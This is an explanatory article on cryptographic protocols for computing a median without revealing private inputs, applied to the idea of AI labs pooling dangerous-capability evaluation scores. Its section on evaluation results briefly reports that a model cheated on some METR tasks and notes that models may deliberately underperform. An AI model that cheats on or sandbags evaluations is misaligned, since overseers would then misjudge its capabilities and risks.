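# Computing medians over encrypted data, and whether rival AI labs could use it to pool safety evaluation results

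## The problem: a shared statistic from scores nobody wants to show

Several organisations that each hold a private number can find the median of those numbers (the middle one when they are sorted) without showing them to one another. They can do this with protocols from secure multiparty computation (MPC), the part of cryptography in which parties jointly compute a function of their private inputs and learn only its output. *Federated Analytics* (Elkordy, Ezzeldin and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical use, in which an authority finds the median salary across a set of companies without learning what any one employee earns or which company pays them.

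The companies that build the most advanced AI models also withhold some results of their dangerous-capability evaluations, which test how far a model could help with serious harm such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. With a median protocol, they could publish one figure for the whole group while keeping each model's score secret. The cryptography is the best-understood part of this idea. It is much less certain that a figure drawn from so few companies would keep their scores secret, or that the scores would be accurate.

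### What an evaluation yields

An evaluation score means little without its margin of error and the conditions of the test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), illustrates the margin of error with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

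Test conditions can affect a score more than sampling error does. Current models work on long tasks inside a "harness", the software that gives them tools, tracks their progress and lets them retry. They also have a budget of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) collects cases in which such choices changed the result. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a test of simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget. The playbook also describes how METR, an independent evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some of them, and without those runs the estimate fell to about 6 hours.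 Scores are also too low when a model refuses the task or deliberately underperforms, and too high when the questions have leaked into its training data.

To compare models fairly, OpenAI recommends that evaluators keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance. A pooled statistic needs the same controls, because if five labs each tested in their own way, the median would be taken over scores that measure different things.

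Suppose five labs, A to E, have agreed on all of this and score 412, 455, 520, 610 and 733 on a scale from 0 to 1023. These 1,024 possible scores fit in ten binary digits, which makes it easy to count a protocol's steps. The median is C's 520. The margin of error is still wide. If the test had 100 equally weighted questions, the 95% interval around C's score would run from roughly 420 to 620, which includes B's and D's scores.

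### Why developers hold scores back

Competition is the reason with the clearest recent evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details it removed could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions. The assessment concerned the speed of AI research, which is somewhat different from dangerous-capability scores, but a pooled median would likewise make a summary public while keeping the underlying numbers private.

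*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) points out that results from before a model's release alert rivals to coming products, and the rivals may then rush their own release and spend less time on safety. Scores on dangerous tasks also tend to rise with a model's general ability, so a lab that sees a competitor's score can learn that it is falling behind and may cut safety work to catch up. This safety argument for secrecy deserves more weight than the commercial one.

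Reporting a score properly also means disclosing some of what a developer wants to hide. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list details that developers have reason to keep private, including a model's exact version, its architecture, its safeguards and the procedure by which it generates answers. Some of these are also test conditions, which have to be reported with the score. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, call this the bundling problem. Their example is a driver's licence, which shows a doorman every detail on the card when he needs only proof of age. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies the idea to AI governance, where the right tools would let parties share only the information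 a collaboration requires.

Security is a stronger reason to withhold a test's details than its score, because transcripts of a successful attack could teach somebody to repeat it and a score of 733 alone could not. The score does show which model is most worth stealing or misusing, and *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) warns that premature publication can flag capabilities to malicious actors. A pooled figure that named no model would avoid most of that risk.

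The same paper lists fears that keep companies from reporting even to governments: leaks from outside bodies with poor security, lost trade secrets, damaged reputations, and enforcement action based on the results. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) adds legal liability, and notes that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Pooling would help only partly with liability. It keeps the score out of the newspapers, but a court could presumably order the lab to produce its own records.

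Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can test it and publish the results, which leaves less to keep secret. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by an AI testing company, held 78 model reports in November 2026, with figures for each model such as how often attacks get past its safeguards against chemical-weapons requests. Computing a median in secret would be pointless for scores like these, which are already public. The case for pooling rests on unreleased models and on versions without safeguards. Evaluators need the latter to measure the most a model can do, as Bucknall and colleagues explain, and developers have good reason to limit access to them.

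### What a pooled median would add

It is hard to tell where the industry stands from companies' safety reports. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or falsify. Each report also contains only what the company chose to publish. A pooled median would summarise every participant's score on the same test, and a regulator could track it from year to year. If it rose from 520 to 700, the regulator would know that at least three of the five labs had models scoring 700 or above, which no single company's report could establish. Part of the gain would come from the labs having to agree on a test, which needs no cryptography.

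Governments could collect the scores and publish a summary, but this has become harder in the United States. The Trump administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI evaluators to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). It later declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an earlier agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

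Elkordy and colleagues give the usual reason for preferring a median to a mean, that extreme values hardly move the median. If E's model scored 1023 instead of 733, the mean of the five scores would rise from 546 to 604, while the median would stay at 520. This also limits how far one lab can shift the result with a false report.

This robustness is a drawback when the scores measure dangerous capabilities. If E alone had a model that could guide an amateur through building a weapon, the public would want to know, but the median would not reveal it. A regulator who worries about the worst model would rather have the maximum. Another option is to count the labs that score above a danger threshold. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* suggests that developers report only when a model passes a set threshold, and the count would be a pooled version of that. With a threshold of 600, the count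 here would be two.

The maximum and the median are both order statistics. The k-th order statistic, or k-th ranked element, is the value in position k when the values are sorted in increasing order. In the example, the first is 412, the third is the median and the fifth is the maximum, 733. With an even number of parties there are two middle values, so the parties must agree beforehand whether to publish the lower one, the higher one or their average. This could easily come up, since the pilot exercise in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had four developers.

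### Computing without a trusted party

The obvious way to get the median is for all five labs to send their scores to someone they trust, who announces 520 and discards the rest. Bucknall and colleagues consider this kind of neutral intermediary for AI evaluations in general. It needs no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and someone would have to make sure the intermediary was unbiased. Trask and colleagues see a deeper problem, which they call recursive oversight. Whoever oversees the information becomes the best-informed party, so someone else then has to oversee them.

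Cryptographers design protocols that need no trusted party, but they define security by comparison with one. They imagine an "ideal" party that never leaks information or makes mistakes, takes everyone's inputs, and returns only the output. A protocol is secure if participants can learn and influence no more than they could if the ideal party ran the computation.

Secret sharing is one way to meet that standard. It splits a number into random pieces, or shares, that reveal nothing about the number until all of them are combined. Suppose three firms, P, Q and R, hold the numbers 3, 5 and 9 and want to know only the total. They do all their arithmetic modulo 20, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 20. (The modulus has to be larger than any possible total.) P picks two shares at random, 14 and 8, and then chooses 1 as the third so that the three add up to its number (14 + 8 + 1 = 23,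 which leaves 3). P keeps the 14, sends the 8 to Q and sends the 1 to R. Q and R split and share out their own numbers in the same way.

| | Share held by P | Share held by Q | Share held by R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P's number, 3 | 14 | 8 | 1 |
| Q's number, 5 | 6 | 17 | 2 |
| R's number, 9 | 11 | 3 | 15 |
| Column total, modulo 20 | 11 | 8 | 18 |

Each firm adds up the column it holds and announces the result. The three results add up to 11 + 8 + 18 = 37, which is 17 modulo 20, the correct total of 3 + 5 + 9. Q has seen an 8 from P, but P drew it at random and would have been just as likely to draw it if its number had been 19. Q can subtract its own 5 from the total to learn that P's and R's numbers add up to 12. It could have done the same if a trusted party had announced the 17, so by that standard the protocol has leaked nothing.

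A median takes more work than a sum. When the firms add their shares, they get shares of the total, but they have no equally simple way to tell which of two shared numbers is larger. They have to build each comparison out of many small operations, most of which require more messages.

Homomorphic encryption (HE) is another way to reach the same goal. It allows arithmetic on ciphertexts, the encrypted values, so a computer can combine encryptions of 3 and 5 into an encryption of 8 without decrypting any of them. The five labs could send encrypted scores to a server, which would compute and return an encrypted median. Somebody must then decrypt the median, and anyone who holds the whole key could also decrypt every score. The usual remedy is threshold decryption, in which the labs split the key among themselves and a set number of them must cooperate to decrypt anything.

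According to Trask and colleagues, HE needs heavy computation even for simple tasks, while MPC needs less computation but more messages. With either method, the size of the job matters a great deal, and finding the median of five ten-digit binary numbers is a small job. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says that running a large language model under full encryption is several orders of magnitude away from being practical, but suggests MPC or encryption for small steps such as combining scores.

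### Honest protocols and honest numbers

The sum of 17 came out right because all three firms followed the rules. A semi-honest party follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. The protocol above is safe against such a party, but it fails against a malicious party, which may deviate from the rules in any way. R can wait until P and Q have announced 11 and 8, work out privately that the true total is 17, and then announce 13 instead of its 18. The announcements then add up to 32, which leaves 12, and the others accept that as the total. Protocols built to withstand malicious parties include checks that expose such false announcements.

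But R can cheat more simply, in a way no such check will catch, by entering a 4 instead of its 9 at the start. The total again comes out as 12, and every step after the first is correct. An ideal trusted party would be fooled too, because it adds up whatever it receives. R loses only the chance to see the true total before choosing its lie.

This is why three properties need separate treatment, and Trask and colleagues explain the differences with a letter. *Input privacy* means that the computation reveals nothing beyond its output, and it corresponds to the envelope. *Output privacy* means that the output itself does not reveal an individual input, and it corresponds to the sender leaving sensitive things out of the letter. Even a perfect envelope does not provide output privacy. If Q and R share their inputs after the sum, they can subtract their 5 and 9 from the 17 to get P's 3, even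 though the protocol worked correctly. With the five labs, the published 520 is exactly one lab's score, and C knows which lab it belongs to.

The remaining property is *truth of inputs*. Its closest equivalent in the letter is the signature, which is part of what Trask and colleagues call input verification. A signature proves that lab A sent the number 412, and newer techniques can prove particular facts about an input, such as its source or date, but neither proves that A's model really earned 412. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* expects some developers to report inaccurate or incomplete information, deliberately or by accident, and evaluations offer many opportunities for both. Lab D, for example, could run the test on a tenth of the agreed token budget. If its score shrank in the proportion that the UK institute measured, D would enter about 384 instead of 610. Its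 model would really have produced that score, but the published median would drop from 520 to 455.

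## What the security proofs establish: computing a median without seeing the data

*Secure Computation of the kth-Ranked Element* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Pinkas, 2004) introduced the standard protocols for finding a median without seeing the data, one for two parties and another for any number of parties. The journal version, *Secure Computation of the Median (and Other Elements of Specified Ranks)* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Pinkas, 2010), contains the full proofs. Participants in both protocols see some intermediate results, which would normally count as a leak. The proofs establish that nothing leaks here, because a party could work out those results anyway once it knows the median.

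Aggarwal and colleagues had large datasets in mind, such as those of two health insurers who want the median life expectancy of their insured smokers. Cryptographers could already compute any function in secret by writing it as a circuit of logic gates, but larger circuits take more work to run, and a circuit for the median has to read in every digit of the data. Two firms with a million salaries each, each salary written in 20 binary digits, would have to feed in 40 million digits. In the newer protocols, each party does most of the work privately on its own data, and the parties use cryptography only for a few small steps.

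### Two parties: discarding half the data each round

In *The kth-Ranked Element*, a textbook chapter on the secure method, Hazay and Lindell (2010) trace it to a 1982 algorithm by Michael Rodeh that did not keep the data private.

Suppose X holds the numbers 3, 8, 15 and 21, and Y holds 5, 11, 12 and 30. We take the median of these eight numbers to be the fourth smallest, which is 11. In each round, each party finds the median of its remaining numbers (again the lower of the two middle ones), and the parties compare their medians. The party with the smaller median discards that number and everything below it. The other party discards everything above its median.

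| Round | X still holds | Y still holds | Numbers compared | What both parties learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 8, 15, 21 | 5, 11, 12, 30 | 8 and 11 | X's is smaller |
| 2 | 15, 21 | 5, 11 | 15 and 5 | X's is not smaller |
| 3 | 15 | 11 | 15 and 11 | The smaller number is 11 |

The parties never discard the median. In round 1, X drops 3 and 8. Five numbers are larger than 8 (X's 15 and 21, and Y's 11, 12 and 30), but only four can be larger than the median, so 3 and 8 are both too low. Y drops 12 and 30. Four numbers are smaller than 12, but only three can be smaller than the median, so 12 and 30 are both too high. Because the parties have removed two numbers from below the median and two from above it, 11 is still the median of what remains.

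They can use a protocol devised by Andrew Yao for the comparisons. One party writes the comparison as a small circuit and replaces every 0 and 1 in it with a random-looking label. The other party gets the labels for its own number by *oblivious transfer*, which lets it receive each label without revealing which one it took. This takes one transfer per binary digit. It then evaluates the scrambled circuit. Both parties learn which number is larger and nothing else about the other's number.

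The same protocol can find the k-th smallest value in the combined data, for any k. Each party keeps its k smallest values and pads its list with artificial values at the extremes of the range, so that the two lists are equally long and the value sought is their median. Padding can also hide how much data each party has.

### Why the comparisons give nothing away

Besides the number 11, X learns that its 8 was smaller than Y's median and that its 15 was not smaller than Y's next median. To show that this is harmless, Aggarwal and colleagues compare the protocol with the ideal trusted party described earlier. They must prove that for every efficient attacker on the real protocol, there is an efficient attacker in the ideal setting that achieves the same results, up to differences that any efficient program has only a negligible chance of detecting.

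For semi-honest parties this amounts to a simpler test: whether X could have written a record equivalent to everything it saw during the protocol, using only its own numbers and the final answer. If so, taking part taught X nothing beyond that answer. Cryptographers call the procedure that writes such a record a *simulator*, and much of a security proof consists of constructing one.

The simulator for this example is short and uses only X's four numbers and the answer, 11. X's first median was 8, which is less than 11, so the simulator writes "mine is smaller" and crosses out 3 and 8. X's next median was 15, which is more than 11, so the simulator writes "mine is not smaller" and crosses out 21. That leaves X with 15, so the 11 must have come from Y. The resulting record is identical to the one in the table.

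This works because X's median is below the overall median exactly when it is below Y's median. Both directions follow from counting, again with four numbers on each side:

- Suppose X's median were below the overall median, but Y's were no larger than X's. Then two of X's numbers and two of Y's would be below the overall median. That makes four, and only three numbers can be below the fourth of eight.
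- Suppose X's median were smaller than Y's, but not below the overall median. Then X's top two numbers and Y's top three would all be above the overall median. That makes five, and there is room for only four.

The argument is the same for lists of any length, and by symmetry Y can write its record too.

Rastogi, Swamy and Hicks (2017), in *Wys*, used a computer to check this reasoning for two parties with two numbers each. They wrote the protocol in a programming language built for such proofs. One version outputs only the median, and a faster one also shows both parties the result of the first comparison. Earlier work had measured a thirtyfold speed-up from the faster approach for lists of 64. The computer verified that if one party's numbers and the median stay the same, that party sees the same messages whatever the other party's numbers are. The proof covers only semi-honest parties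 and assumes that the underlying cryptographic software works, which Rastogi and colleagues did not verify.

### Many parties: a binary search for the answer

With more than two parties, Aggarwal and colleagues search through the possible answers instead of the data. Everyone knows the range of allowed values, the number of values each party holds, the total number n and the rank k that they want. Each round has three steps:

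1. The parties take the middle of the current range as a guess, rounding up if necessary.
2. Each party privately counts how many of its own values are below the guess and how many are above it.
3. The parties put these counts into a secure computation, which adds them up and outputs only "lower", "higher" or "done".

The output is "lower" if at least k values are below the guess, because the k-th smallest value must then be among them. It is "higher" if at least n − k + 1 values are above the guess. Otherwise the guess is the answer, and the output is "done". If five labs want the third-lowest of their five scores, the output is "lower" when three or more scores are below the guess, "higher" when three or more are above it, and "done" otherwise.

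With the scores from the earlier example (412, 455, 520, 610 and 733), the search goes like this:

| Round | Range | Guess | Scores below (hidden) | Scores above (hidden) | What the labs see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1023 | 512 | 2 | 3 | Higher |
| 2 | 513–1023 | 768 | 5 | 0 | Lower |
| 3 | 513–767 | 640 | 4 | 1 | Lower |
| 4 | 513–639 | 576 | 3 | 2 | Lower |
| 5 | 513–575 | 544 | 3 | 2 | Lower |
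| 6 | 513–543 | 528 | 3 | 2 | Lower |
| 7 | 513–527 | 520 | 2 | 2 | Done |

Suppose somebody reads in a newspaper that the median was 520, and knows that scores run from 0 to 1023. The first guess must have been 512, and the result must have been "higher" because 520 is above 512. That leaves 513 to 1023, so the next guess must have been 768 and the result "lower". The reader can continue to the last row and fill in everything except the two hidden columns. In the two-party protocol X needed its own numbers to write its record, but here an attacker can write it "without even using its input", in the words of the 2004 paper.

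Labs that pool everything they saw during the search also learn only what their own scores and the median reveal. If A, B, D and E did this, they could work out C's score from their own four scores and the median of 520, but they could have done the same if a trusted party had announced the median.

The counts in the hidden columns must stay secret. In the protocol that Aggarwal and colleagues published, each party's counts go into the secure computation and nobody sees them. Wang and Chau's *Practically Efficient Secure Computation of Rank-based Statistics Over Distributed Datasets* (2023) describes the protocol as if each party broadcast its own counts, and criticises it for exposing individual data when each party holds a single value. The criticism would be right if the labs did broadcast their counts, because E would have announced that its score was below 768 and above 640, and everyone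 would know it was between 641 and 767. Publishing only the totals would also reveal more than the median does. Five scores are below 768 and four are below 640, so the totals show that one lab scored between 640 and 767.

The proof treats the secure computation in each round as if a trusted party carried it out. A general result called a *composition theorem* allows the labs to replace that party with a real protocol, as long as the protocol is itself secure. The full search can therefore withstand only as many colluding parties as the protocol chosen for step 3 can.

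### When the answer must stay hidden

The simulation argument assumes that every participant is supposed to learn the exact median. If the labs wanted to publish only whether the median was above 600, or to add random noise to it before publication, they could not run this search first, because the "higher" and "lower" results would reveal the exact median, 520, to them.

Such cases need a different design. *SafeStats* (2026) includes a two-party protocol that outputs a percentile in secret shares. Each party receives a number that looks random, and the two numbers add up to the percentile. Neither party knows the percentile, so neither could work out the steps of a search that led to it. Such a protocol must therefore keep its intermediate results hidden, which rules out the shortcut that makes the older protocols efficient.

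When the parties may learn the answer, the step-by-step shortcut works for more than medians. In *Secure Computation From Millionaire*, shelat and Venkitasubramaniam identify a large class of functions that parties can compute more efficiently this way. But each protocol needs its own proof that the answer implies everything the parties see along the way. A later protocol for the k-th ranked element, from *Comparison-based MPC in Star Topology* by Chandran, Hazay and colleagues, does leak some intermediate values.

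### What the protocols cost

The two-party protocol takes about log₂(2k) rounds, with one comparison in each. For two firms with a million salaries each (k = 1 million), that is 21 rounds. If each salary has 20 binary digits, the firms enter about 840 digits into secure computations, instead of 40 million. The total communication is proportional to the product of log M, log k and a factor that depends on the strength of the encryption, where M is the number of possible values.

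The number of rounds in the multiparty search depends on the size of the range of possible values, M, not on the amount of data. It is at most log₂ M, or ten for scores from 0 to 1023, whether each lab has one score or a million. The overhead of each round is proportional to the number of parties times log M. Two parties can also use this protocol, and Elkordy and colleagues give its overhead as log² M, compared with log M × log k for the two-party protocol. The two-party protocol therefore has less overhead when the parties hold few values from a very wide range.

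Both protocols are fairly close to the theoretical minimum for communication. Even without privacy, two parties must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to the smaller of log n and log M to find a median. The secure two-party protocol needs roughly the product of the two. *Communication Complexity and Secure Function Evaluation* describes a general way to make any two-party protocol secure while keeping its communication low, and applies it to a median protocol that needs only about log n bits. Aggarwal and colleagues object that this requires a slow public-key operation for every item of data, which they were trying to avoid.

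### Ties

The security proof for the two-party protocol can fail when some values are equal. X's simulator works only if X can work out how many of Y's numbers are below the median. If all the numbers are different, X can do this by subtraction: three of the eight numbers are below 11 and two of them are X's, so one is Y's. If several numbers equal the median, subtraction no longer works, and the comparisons can give X information that the median does not.

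Aggarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by making all the numbers distinct. Each party adds binary digits to the end of every number to mark which party it belongs to and its position in that party's list. With a million salaries, this adds 21 digits to each number and roughly doubles the work. A small leak remains, because X may learn how many of Y's numbers are below the median, which X could not have worked out from the median alone when there are ties.

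The multiparty search handles ties without any change. If B and C had both scored 520, one score would be below the guess of 520 and two would be above it, and the result would still be "done".

### Catching parties that change their answers

A malicious lab might give false counts partway through the search. Suppose D answers honestly through round 6 and then, in round 7, says that its score of 610 is below 520. Three scores would then appear to be below the guess, so the search would move down to the range from 513 to 519, where no lab has a score.

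To prevent this, Aggarwal and colleagues add consistency checks inside the secure computation. For each lab, the computation keeps two hidden numbers from round to round, which record how many of the lab's values must be below the current range and how many must be above it. In round 4, D reported a score above 576 and the search then moved down, so D must have one score above the range from then on. When D reports none above 520 in round 7, the check fails and the protocol stops. The labs pass the hidden numbers between rounds in encrypted and authenticated form, so nobody can read or alter them.

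D could also make up its answers as it goes along, without contradicting itself. The proof for malicious parties is meant to show that this gives D no extra power. It works by hypothetically running D's strategy many times from saved copies, to see how D would answer at every possible guess u. If D reports l values below u and g values above u, the rest of its values must equal u. If the number of these leftover values, added up over all possible guesses, equals the number of values D is supposed to hold, then D's answers describe one definite dataset. D could have given that dataset to a trusted party at the start, with the same effect.

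The published checks ensure only that the leftover values come to *at most* the right number, so they can come to fewer. D could claim that its value is above 512 in round 1, below every later guess down to 520, and then above 516, 518 and 519. No whole number is both above 519 and below 520, but each answer passes every check. After ten rounds the range is empty and the labs have no median. The counts are hidden, so the other labs cannot tell who was responsible.

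Wang and Chau complain that the checks leave room for cheating and may make the results less accurate. This gap supports the first complaint more than the second, because D's trick can make a run fail, but any false median it produces is one D could have got by entering a false score. The gap is easy to close. The published protocol already requires a lab to report no values below the bottom of the whole scale and none above the top, and the labs would need to apply the same kind of check at the ends of the *current* range, where each lab's count must exactly match the hidden number carried forward. D's claim to be above 519 would then fail the check, because D had already said it was below 520.

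### Why five labs can use something simpler

These protocols save a lot of work when the parties hold large datasets, but five labs with one score each have only five numbers in total. The labs can rank the scores by comparing every pair, which takes ten comparisons.

Each comparison gives a hidden 1 to the lab with the higher score and a hidden 0 to the other. Adding up each lab's results gives 0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C, 3 for D and 4 for E, and a lab's rank is its total plus one. The labs do this on encrypted or secret-shared values, so nobody sees the totals. They then compute another hidden digit for each lab, which is 1 if its rank is three and 0 otherwise. They multiply each lab's score by its digit and add up the products. Four of the products are zero, so the sum is C's score, 520. They decrypt only this sum.

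*Secure Computation of the kth-Ranked Element in a Star Network* (2019) uses this approach. Its protocol compares each pair once and breaks ties by the parties' position in a fixed list. The parties communicate through a central server, so they do not need a channel between every two of them. All the comparisons can run at the same time, which keeps the number of rounds constant, whereas in the binary search the labs must wait for the result of each guess before making the next.

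However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of parties. Five parties make 10 pairs, but 1,000 parties make 499,500. Wang and Chau designed their own protocol to avoid this growth. It goes back to the binary search, but computes in hidden form whether each party's value is above or below the guess, then adds up the results. The work therefore grows only in proportion to the number of parties. This difference would matter for a survey of 1,000 firms, but hardly for the handful of companies that build the most advanced AI models.

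Some faster ranking protocols give up some privacy. The protocol in *Secure Computation of the kth-ranked Integer on Blockchains* (Blass and Kerschbaum, 2019) needs only three rounds however many parties there are, but it aims for slightly weaker security than an ideal trusted party would provide. *Secure Computation of the kth-Ranked Element in a Star Network* notes that some competing protocols reveal the order of the inputs. This would be a serious leak for AI labs, because D would learn that E was ahead of it. Labs should therefore check what a protocol's proof allows participants to see before choosing it, especially since they have so few scores that they have little need for the extra speed.

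### What the proofs leave out

Aggarwal and colleagues write that they "cannot hope to avoid" a malicious party refusing to take part, stopping early or substituting a false input.

The other parties can at least see a refusal, and they may be able to respond to it. But it changes the median. If E stays away, four scores remain, and the median, taken as the lower of the two middle scores, falls from 520 to 455. No protocol can make E join, so a regulator or an agreement among the labs would have to.

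The definition of security allows an unfair outcome in which one party receives the result first and quits before the others get it. Aggarwal and colleagues do not try to prevent this, because the known remedies are complicated and none is perfect.

The security proofs don't cover false inputs, because these would also fool a trusted party. The consistency checks force a lab to use the same score throughout the search, but it can be any score on the scale, including the 384 that D got on a reduced token budget.

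## What timing experiments show: the cost of medians under encryption

Computing the median of five labs' encrypted scores could take from about a second to a minute or two, depending on the method. Researchers have timed several designs on lists of eight to a million values. The slower designs use homomorphic encryption (HE), which is slow at comparing numbers, and finding a median consists almost entirely of comparisons.

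### Why "greater than" is hard to compute

The most detailed experiments use CKKS, an HE scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers. One CKKS ciphertext holds a list of numbers, each in its own slot. A computer can add or multiply two lists slot by slot without decrypting them, or rotate a list so that every number moves by the same number of places. Each operation adds a little noise, so the results are approximate.

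Additions and multiplications can compute any polynomial, but "is x greater than y?" is not a polynomial, because its answer jumps from 0 to 1 as x passes y and polynomials change smoothly. Programmers therefore approximate the comparison with a polynomial that stays close to 0 when x is smaller and close to 1 when x is larger, and climbs steeply in between. Making the climb steeper takes more multiplications.

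Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Ranking, Order Statistics, and Sorting under CKKS*, computed medians with two polynomials from earlier work by Jung Hee Cheon and colleagues:

g(x) = (4589x − 16577x³ + 25614x⁵ − 12860x⁷) / 1024

f(x) = (35x − 35x³ + 21x⁵ − 5x⁷) / 16

The computer takes the difference between two values on a scale from 0 to 1, applies g three times and then applies f twice. Each g makes a small difference about 4.5 times larger, and f pushes numbers that are already near 1 or −1 even closer. Adding 1 and halving turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Here is what these settings give for lab C's 520 and three possible scores of a rival, after dividing each score by 1023:

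| Scores compared | Difference | After g three times | After f twice | Result (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 and 455 | 0.064 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 520 and 510 | 0.0098 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 520 and 519 | 0.00098 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Scores ten points apart give the right result, but scores one point apart give 0.70, which is neither a yes nor a no. More rounds would fix this but require more multiplications, and a ciphertext allows only a limited number in a row before it needs a very slow refresh. Mazzone and colleagues tested their code on values with two decimal places and warn that users with more precise data must adjust the settings.

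### Ranking the whole list at once

Older methods sort an encrypted list by comparing and swapping pairs of values, which takes many comparisons one after another. Mazzone and colleagues use the fact that one CKKS operation acts on every slot at the same time. They arrange the slots so that a single run of the comparison polynomial covers every pair:

1. The server treats the encrypted list as the top row of a square grid and copies it into all the other rows. It does this by rotating the list and adding it to itself, which doubles the number of copies each time, so eight rows take three rounds.
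2. It makes a second grid in which the list runs down the side, so that A's score fills the first row, B's the second, and so on.
3. It compares the two grids cell by cell.
4. It adds up each column and then adds 0.5, which gives each score's rank.
5. It applies another polynomial that returns roughly 1 for ranks between 2.5 and 3.5 and roughly 0 for all others. It multiplies the scores by these results and adds up the products.

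For the five labs, the grid of comparisons looks like this. Everything in it stays encrypted.

| | A: 412 | B: 455 | C: 520 | D: 610 | E: 733 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher than A? | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Higher than B? | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Higher than C? | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Higher than D? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Higher than E? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rank (sum + 0.5) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
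| Is the rank 3? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row selects C's score of 520. The real grid would be eight by eight because its sides must be a power of two, and the server would blank out the unused cells. With an even number of labs, the server can extract both middle scores and average them.

Ties need a correction. If B had also scored 520, B and C would both have rank 2.5, and no score would have rank 3. The server can find ties from the comparisons it has already made, because 4c(1 − c) equals 1 when a comparison result c is 0.5 (a tie) and 0 when c is 0 or 1. It then moves one tied score up half a place and the other down half a place.

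Near-ties can cause small errors in the median. If B had scored 519, the comparison result of 0.70 would make B and C look almost tied. Depending on their order in the list, the correction might put B in third place, making the median 519 instead of 520. This error is much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

### Running times, memory and errors

Mazzone and colleagues ran their tests on a server with 32 processor cores and 512 GB of memory. For a list of 128 values, it computed the ranks in 5.76 seconds, found the position of the smallest or largest value in 12.83 seconds and sorted the whole list in 78.64 seconds. Computing a median takes slightly less time than a full sort, so the median of five or ten scores should take less than 80 seconds on this machine.

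Using a single processor thread, the server took 15.65 seconds to find the minimum of 8 values and 31.95 seconds for 128. The time only roughly doubled for a list 16 times as long because one run of the comparison polynomial covers either list. The grid grows with the square of the list's length, and once it no longer fits in one ciphertext, the server has to compare blocks of values separately. Finding the minimum of 1,024 values took 33 minutes on one thread. Memory is not an obstacle for the labs, since the median of 8 values needed about 6 GB.

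These times are much shorter than those in older work. In 2013, another group needed about six hours to sort 40 encrypted values. Mazzone and colleagues report 12.83 seconds for finding the largest of 128 values, compared with about 5 minutes for a recent system called NEXUS and 92 minutes for an older one. The comparison somewhat understates NEXUS's speed, because NEXUS can process 64 such lists in the same ciphertext, taking less than 5 seconds per list, but the labs would have only one list and so wouldn't benefit from this.

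The ranks can also be wrong, especially with polynomials that take less computation. In a test on 128 values, a setting that took about 3.5 seconds placed every value within one position of its true rank. Values close together were more likely to swap places.

Rovida, Leporati and Basile (2026), in *Lightweight sorting in approximate homomorphic encryption*, kept the grid but replaced the polynomials. They sorted 128 values in about 22 seconds on a MacBook Pro, using about 3 GB of memory. Their method also handled values 0.001 apart, which is almost exactly one point on the labs' scale.

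The comparison starts from a smooth S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−kx)), where x is the difference between two values and k sets the steepness. A polynomial can approximate a smooth curve more easily than a sudden jump, where the approximation ripples on both sides. A "cleaning" polynomial, 3y² − 2y³, then moves each result y towards 0 or 1. With k = 2400, a difference of 0.001 gives 0.917 on the ideal curve, and three cleanings raise this to 0.980, 0.999 and 1.000.

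The faster method selects the wanted rank with the function sin(πx)/(πx), where x is the distance from that rank. The function equals 1 when x is 0 and 0 at every other whole number, so approximating it takes little computation, but it works well only if the ranks are very close to whole numbers. If B and C scored 519 and 520, and a failed comparison left both with a rank of 2.5, the function would return about 0.64 for each, and the computed median would be roughly 660. The older selector would return about a half for each, giving a harmless 519.5. Labs that used the faster method would therefore have to match its settings to the precision of their scores.

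When the settings did match, the method passed every test, including lists of identical values and lists in which neighbouring values were exactly 0.001 apart. Rovida and colleagues counted a result as correct if every value was within 0.001 of the true one, so a published median could be off by about a point. The running time varied by only a few seconds between 8 and 128 values. Some of the speedup over the earlier times may come from the newer processor, but the new circuit also needs far fewer successive multiplications, at most 29 at a precision of 0.01, compared with up to 65 before.

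### One customer and a cloud, or several owners

The CKKS experiments assume that all the data belongs to one customer. In the scenario on Mazzone and colleagues' conference slides, the customer encrypts a dataset and sends it to a cloud company, which computes statistics without seeing the data. The customer then decrypts the result. The five labs could not use this arrangement unchanged, because none of them should hold the whole key.

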